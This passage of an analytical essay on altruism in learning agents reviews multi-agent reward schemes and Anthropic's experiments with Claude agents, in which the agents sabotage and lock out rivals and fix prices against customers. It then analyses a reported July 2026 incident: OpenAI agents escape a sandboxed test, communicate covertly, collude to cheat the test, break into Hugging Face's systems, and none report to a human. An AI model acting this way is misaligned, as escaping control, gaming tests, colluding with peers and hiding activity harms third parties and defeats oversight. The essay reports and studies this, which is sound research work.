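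The reply is right that reward need not become the agent's goal, but this also weakens the case for the proposal. If training teaches an agent whatever rules of thumb work, a designer who rewards altruism may get an agent that protects anything that resembles a team-mate. That rule could succeed throughout training, as the CoinRun agent's rule did in every training level.

Even an agent that really does value the satisfaction of others could pose a problem. The second commenter imagined it creating trillions of agents whose only wish is that it do whatever it likes. If each agent's satisfaction counts equally, a trillion of these would outweigh eight billion people by 125 to 1. Averaging satisfaction over everyone doesn't help, because the new agents would dominate the average. Counting only those who already exist would remove the incentive to create them, but would also leave out future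 people. The commenter remained worried but did not think the problem unsolvable in principle. A researcher could look for it on a small scale, in a game where an agent can either help a needy partner or create a new one that is easier to please.

A third participant argued that even success might not be enough, because human altruism is weak. Few people wish harm to the beetle *Helophorus sibiricus*, but most would destroy a nest of them that was in the way of something they cared about. A powerful AI with the same degree of concern for humans might see them as a threat to important things, and would at the very least take away their ability to damage those things. The proposer would accept that restriction if nobody was unduly harmed and ordinary activities didn't count as damage.

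Stronger rewards for helping might produce more compassion than humans have, as the proposer expected, but how much compassion is needed depends on what the agent gives up by helping. An agent that gives others a weight of λ spares them when λ times their loss is greater than what it would gain by pushing them aside. As it becomes more capable, it may find more valuable uses for the land and energy that humans use, and a weight that was high enough in every training game could then be too low. Varying what the agent must give up to help can show when it stops helping, but only within the range of sacrifices that the game offers.

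### Helping without knowing the goal

The proposed reward for compassion includes other agents' rewards, which a designer can read directly in a game but not in real life. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tried to avoid needing those rewards by training a helper to give another agent, called the leader, more choices. Having more choices is useful for most goals, so the helper doesn't need to know the leader's goal.

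They measured choice in three ways. The simplest counts the situations the leader can reach within n steps. Another uses entropy, which is high when many situations are about equally likely after n steps. The one that takes the least computation depends only on the leader's next move and is high when the leader is about equally likely to choose any of several moves.

On a small grid, the leader had to pass through a door to reach an apple, and only the helper could hold the door open, by standing on a switch. Helpers learned to do so if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a foraging game where two agents had to collect apples together, the helper did about as well as one trained on the same reward as the leader. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect the leader from its pursuers, and the leader got caught less often than when the helpers were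 trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think the helpers did better in tag because a reward based on the leader's choice gives constant feedback, while the leader's reward changed mainly when it got caught.

The method can also lead helpers to obstruct the leader. In another grid, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor that the leader could enter without help. Some helpers with a short planning horizon stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few choices. Planning further ahead solved the problem on that grid. But people often want things that narrow their options, such as a demanding career or a child, and a helper that aims only to give them more choices might discourage them from pursuing these. The measure of choice that takes the least computation has a related flaw, because a leader with a definite goal moves predictably and so appears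 to have little choice.

These helpers would do better than team-trained agents at helping a partner whose reward is unknown, which is close to how agents would have to help humans under the 2022 proposal. They are weaker evidence of altruism, because they had almost no rewards of their own to give up. In the foraging and tag experiments, the program also calculated how much choice the leader had directly from the leader's policy, which is impossible with a human. A researcher could test whether such a helper would make a sacrifice by giving it apples of its own to collect and counting how many it leaves behind to hold the door.

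## Judging a present-day case: language-model agents that help one another

Most of the agents discussed so far were small networks that learned a single game from scratch. Developers now also train language models to work in teams. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's language-model agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Whether this was altruism depends on what the agents gave up, and explaining their behavior requires knowing how developers reward such teams.

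### Who gets the reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program runs some of that text as commands, such as searching the web or sending a message to another agent. The model is the policy, and an episode is one attempt at a task.

One widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The "group" is this set of attempts and has nothing to do with teams. Each attempt gets an advantage of

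A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is its reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task. If one attempt in four earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attempt more probable and the text of the others less probable. When a whole team makes each attempt, the designer has to decide whose text to adjust.

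The simplest choice is to adjust everyone's text by the same amount. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter model that gathers facts from the web into large tables. A lead copy of the model divides up the task, and other copies, called subagents, search in parallel. The program rewards the final table and gives every token the same advantage, whichever member wrote it. A subagent that found nothing gets as much credit as one that found half the answers, so the scheme is open to the lazy-agent problem. Xu and colleagues accept this because they think more complex credit assignment could give agents ways to earn reward without doing the task properly.

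The trained team scored 40.0% on a measure of how accurately and completely it filled in the tables. A team using the same model before this training scored 31.2%, and a single agent using DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly 170 times larger, scored 41.3%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also used one joint reward, but their method, MAGRPO, gave each agent its own parameters. In one task, two small models summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The reward depended on the summaries' lengths, how similar their vocabulary was, and their use of linking words. The trained pair earned a reward of 94.5%, compared with 23.2% for an untrained pair working in parallel. Liu and colleagues write that the agents in such a team are not self-interested. That is true of their rewards, but we can't infer from it what the agents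 value after training.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, mixed shared and individual reward. Their method, M-GRPO, trains one model as a main agent that answers a question and another as a sub-agent that looks things up for it. The main agent earns reward for a correct answer in the right format. The sub-agent's reward is

β₁ × (its format is valid) + β₂ × (the main agent is correct) + β₃ × (quality of its own work)

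where the designer chooses the three weights and another language model judges the quality. If the format is invalid, the sub-agent gets nothing.

Under this scheme, a sub-agent can lose some of its own reward by helping. Suppose β₂ is 0.5 and β₃ is 0.3, and the sub-agent leaves its assigned work unfinished to check a fact that the main agent needs. If this raises the main agent's chance of being correct by 0.2 and lowers the sub-agent's quality score by 0.3, the sub-agent gains 0.10 and loses 0.09. Training would slightly favour helping, as it would have for an OpenAI Five hero with enough team spirit. On three benchmarks, M-GRPO did better than a version that trained only the main agent.

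The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained only the leader of its team of agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes the company's model of that name, calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Training updates the orchestrator, the agent that creates and directs the others, while the sub-agents stay frozen, so there is no need to work out which sub-agent deserves credit. The paper reports that the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents but often falls back on working alone, so Moonshot gives it extra reward early in training for working in parallel.

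| Method | Who learns | Reward for a team member that isn't the leader | Could it lose reward of its own by helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSeek-R1 | Every agent, through one shared model | The team's result | No |
| MAGRPO (no leader) | Every agent, each with its own model | The team's result | No |
| M-GRPO | Main agent and sub-agent, each with its own model | The team's result and the quality of its own work | Yes |
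| PARL | The orchestrator | None, because it doesn't learn | No |

Of these methods, only M-GRPO could train an agent to give up some of its own score for its team. Outsiders don't know which of them, if any, resembles what OpenAI does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* surveyed industrial systems and found that only Kimi's developer had disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The survey does not claim that OpenAI has published a multi-agent training objective for its coding agent, Codex.

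### Conflict and concession among Claude agents

Language models don't always cooperate when they interact as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with agents built on different versions of its model, Claude.

In one experiment, three copies of the same model version had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each version. With every version, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide.

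Truces of this kind ended 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5, one of the most capable versions. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. But the Mythos versions often locked the other agents out before making peace, so the more capable agents did not behave better in every way.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to find out which programming language made the program run best, and the losers then handed the program over to the winner. Agreeing to the contest could have been in every agent's interest, since each had some chance of winning and might have finished nothing if the fight had continued. Conceding afterwards looks more like a sacrifice, because the losers gave up what their users had asked for and the winner gained. However, breaking the agreement might have restarted the fight, so conceding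 may also have been each loser's best option. The agent that favoured Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably help it win.

In two other experiments, the agents had separate payoffs but no conflicting instructions from users. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Being copies of one model did not make them cooperate, just as sharing a network does not make agents cooperate unless training rewards them for their combined results.

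The agents cooperated much better in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. The sellers benefited mutually, at their customers' expense.

Even agents with a common goal often failed to work together. Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote conflicting changes, most of which were never included in the game. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing a chief executive or assigning teams to particular jobs made little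 difference.

In another experiment, groups of four chose between two options and could find the better one only if members shared facts the others didn't have. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other versions did so 17% to 36% of the time. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from making individual agents behave well.

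### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how the agents had worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

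About 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had its own task to pass or fail, and many of the tasks may have been impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents mostly worked together to find a way to pass by cheating.

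Some of this work needed volunteers for what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", in which an agent tried something that might produce useful information for the others but was likely to ruin its own attempt. A leading coordinator among the agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had produced nearly all the text they were allowed. Recruiters sometimes pressured these agents heavily. In several cases, the volunteer's run crashed or ended, and the other agents got the information they wanted.

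Agents also helped in ways that required less sacrifice. They usually shared their discoveries even when doing so did not clearly benefit their own tasks, and some passed on what they knew as their runs were ending. The investigators did not see agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

### What the volunteers gave up

The individual-reward test is easy to apply here because every agent had its own score. How much a volunteer sacrificed depends on how likely it was to pass if it hadn't volunteered.

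Sacrificing themselves seemed to hardly reduce many of the volunteers' own chances of passing. Some had little budget left, and others believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer in a way the test didn't allow. Very weak concern for others would be enough to explain a sacrifice by such an agent. Suppose an agent can give up its 2% chance of passing to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it values another agent's success at only a hundredth of its own, the benefit is 300 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 it gives up. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would have to value the others' success at least twenty times as much to make the same sacrifice.

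Three cases show how the agents weighed this:

- An agent called EARLY had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it. It agreed to an experiment after others urged it to, reasoning that its "own utility" might be "already near zero".
- KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it had no score left to lose and that the information could help hundreds of others. It decided to keep its promise.
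- An agent called 49903 had proposed one kind of experiment and prepared to run it. Shortly before submitting its answer, it judged that the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its own task, and called the experiment off.

The first two agents judged that they had little to lose. The third judged that it still had a good chance of passing, and it didn't give up that chance. These are only three cases, but they suggest that the agents were less willing to sacrifice themselves when they had more to lose.

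According to the investigators, however, the test's scoring did not include the check that the agents feared. Some volunteers who thought they had already failed may therefore have had a good chance of passing, in which case they gave up more than they realised. Behavioural altruism depends on the actual loss, but an agent's motive has to be judged by the loss it expected.

The training-reward test is harder to apply. The agents were being evaluated rather than trained, so they had no training reward to lose. We would need to know how OpenAI's training would have scored the same behaviour, but its reward scheme is not public.

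Language models provide evidence for the motive test that small game-playing networks can't, because they write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent wrote that it would never see the results of its experiment but that running it would be altruistic. Another considered whether a peer's success would improve its own score, then decided to help anyway because it had plenty of budget.

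But an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what drives its behaviour, and people had read only a small part of that reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to find and summarise the important passages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made its choice of examples too charitable. They also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

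### Why the agents helped

There are at least five possible explanations, and several of them could be true at once.

OpenAI believes that the unsanctioned collaboration began as a side effect of training agents to work together. It trains its frontier models to divide up tasks and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed the agents' reasoning during training, it found that agents without the tool had, in rare cases, improvised other ways to communicate. In some of these cases, one agent left notes for its own use, and another found them and realised that it wasn't alone. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

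This explanation has the best evidence because OpenAI could examine the training itself. It accounts well for agents seeking each other out and sharing information, but not for an agent ruining its own attempt to help the others. An agent can learn that teamwork benefits it without learning to help when doing so leaves it worse off.

In September 2026, some people who had read about the incident proposed a more specific cause. They suggested that OpenAI had trained agents in groups, where each agent submitted an answer and was rewarded for the group's total score. In a group of 20, an agent with a 60% chance of succeeding would raise its expected reward by giving up that chance if doing so made each of the other 19 more than about 3.2 percentage points likelier to succeed. For an agent with a 2% chance, a gain of just over 0.1 points each would be enough. Training would therefore teach agents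 to sacrifice their own success when the rest of the group gained more than they lost, which is the same logic as kin selection.

This would explain why some agents compared the group's benefit with their own loss. KAM1196A, for instance, considered the "expected aggregate" before deciding to go ahead. OpenAI has also used shared rewards for its Dota 2 and hide-and-seek agents, although we can infer little from that about how it trains language models today. However, the explanation requires training in which agents have their own answers to submit. A subagent that only reports to a leader has no such answer, so rewarding it for the team's result can't teach it to give one up.

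If the proposal is right, the incident also resembles the test in which a guard's reward is no longer shared. The agents in the cybersecurity test were scored separately, so an agent that knew this and helped only to increase its own reward should have stopped helping. The agent that wondered whether a peer's success would improve its score apparently wasn't sure the scores were separate.

A third possibility is that the agents were following instructions. A subagent trained as in WideSeek-R1 earns reward by carrying out the leader's requests well, whether or not it understands their purpose. It could learn to treat any message from another agent as an instruction. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training to collaborate might explain why agents accepted each other's assignments. Subagents in a setup like Kimi's would not learn this from the team's success, because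 their weights are frozen.

The agents' behaviour gives some support for this. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments directly or indirectly from the leading coordinator. One volunteer reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "we should obey collective". Anthropic also found that language models can be too trusting. When one of an agent's four informants kept lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. But obedience can't be the whole explanation. After 49903 proposed its experiment, several agents near the end of their budgets quickly tried it, before the coordinator began assigning recruiters. And 49903 later decided against it for its own reasons.

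The fourth explanation is common interest. Most of the agents wanted the same discovery, and an agent that shares information still has it. Posting a message took little effort and might bring a useful reply. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more time to reason could be more likely to join in, as we would expect if they were looking for help. The investigators' AI analysis also supports this explanation. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, it classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or return a favour. An agent could be in both categories, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

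Common interest probably explains most of the information-sharing. It fits the self-risking experiments less well, because some of them could produce results only after the volunteer's run had ended, when the volunteer could no longer use them.

Finally, the agents may have picked up the habit of helping from human writing. Language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it about loyalty, promises and sacrifice. KAM1196A mentioned fairness when it decided to keep its promise, but a language model that had learned to help in some other way would probably explain its choice in the same words, since these are the words people use.

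Anthropic's models also learned from human text, and they often sabotaged one another. Anthropic suggests that language models have inherited the content of human history but not necessarily the dispositions it produced. The sabotage counts against the idea that human text is enough to make agents helpful, but it doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic gave those agents incompatible tasks, while one OpenAI agent could usually succeed without making another fail.

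The explanations make different predictions about situations that a researcher could set up safely, in a simulation with harmless tasks.

| Explanation | Useful sacrifice that nobody has requested | Peer's request for a sacrifice that would help nobody | Model that never trained in a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits from multi-agent training | Might make it | Might agree | Wouldn't behave this way |
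| Group reward | Makes it if the others gain enough | Refuses | Wouldn't behave this way |
| Obedience to peers | Doesn't make it | Agrees | Might still obey, if it learned to follow instructions from users |
| Common interest | Makes it only if it expects to benefit | Refuses | Would behave the same way |
| Habits from human text | Might make it | Might agree | Would behave the same way |

The explanations based on group reward and obedience make the clearest predictions, and a researcher could tell them apart by varying who asks for the sacrifice and how much the others would gain. The two explanations based on habit are harder to refute because they are consistent with almost any response. Telling those two apart would require versions of the same model from before and after multi-agent training, which probably only the developer has.

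On present evidence, multi-agent training probably taught the agents to look for each other, and their common interest probably gave them a reason to share what they found. Recruiters' requests then seem to have persuaded some agents to give up what little they had to lose. Group reward may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain most of the sacrifices. The public evidence can't confirm or exclude it, because OpenAI has not published how it divides reward among agents and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

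### Who benefited

By helping each other, the agents went against what OpenAI wanted and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. They knew the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Yet of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about any of the unwanted activities, and none did.

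There were exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another asked its peers for permission to email a stranger, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulative. In that case, deferring to a peer prevented some harm, although both agents were still taking part in the attack.

This pattern partly resembles the loyalty within groups that Choi and Bowles simulated, in which altruism towards one's own side goes with hostility to outsiders. However, the agents showed little sign of wanting to hurt Hugging Face. They gave its interests very little weight compared with their peers' chances of passing a test. The individual-reward test can't detect this problem because it covers only the helper and the agent being helped. A designer who wants altruistic agents also has to measure how their help affects everyone else.
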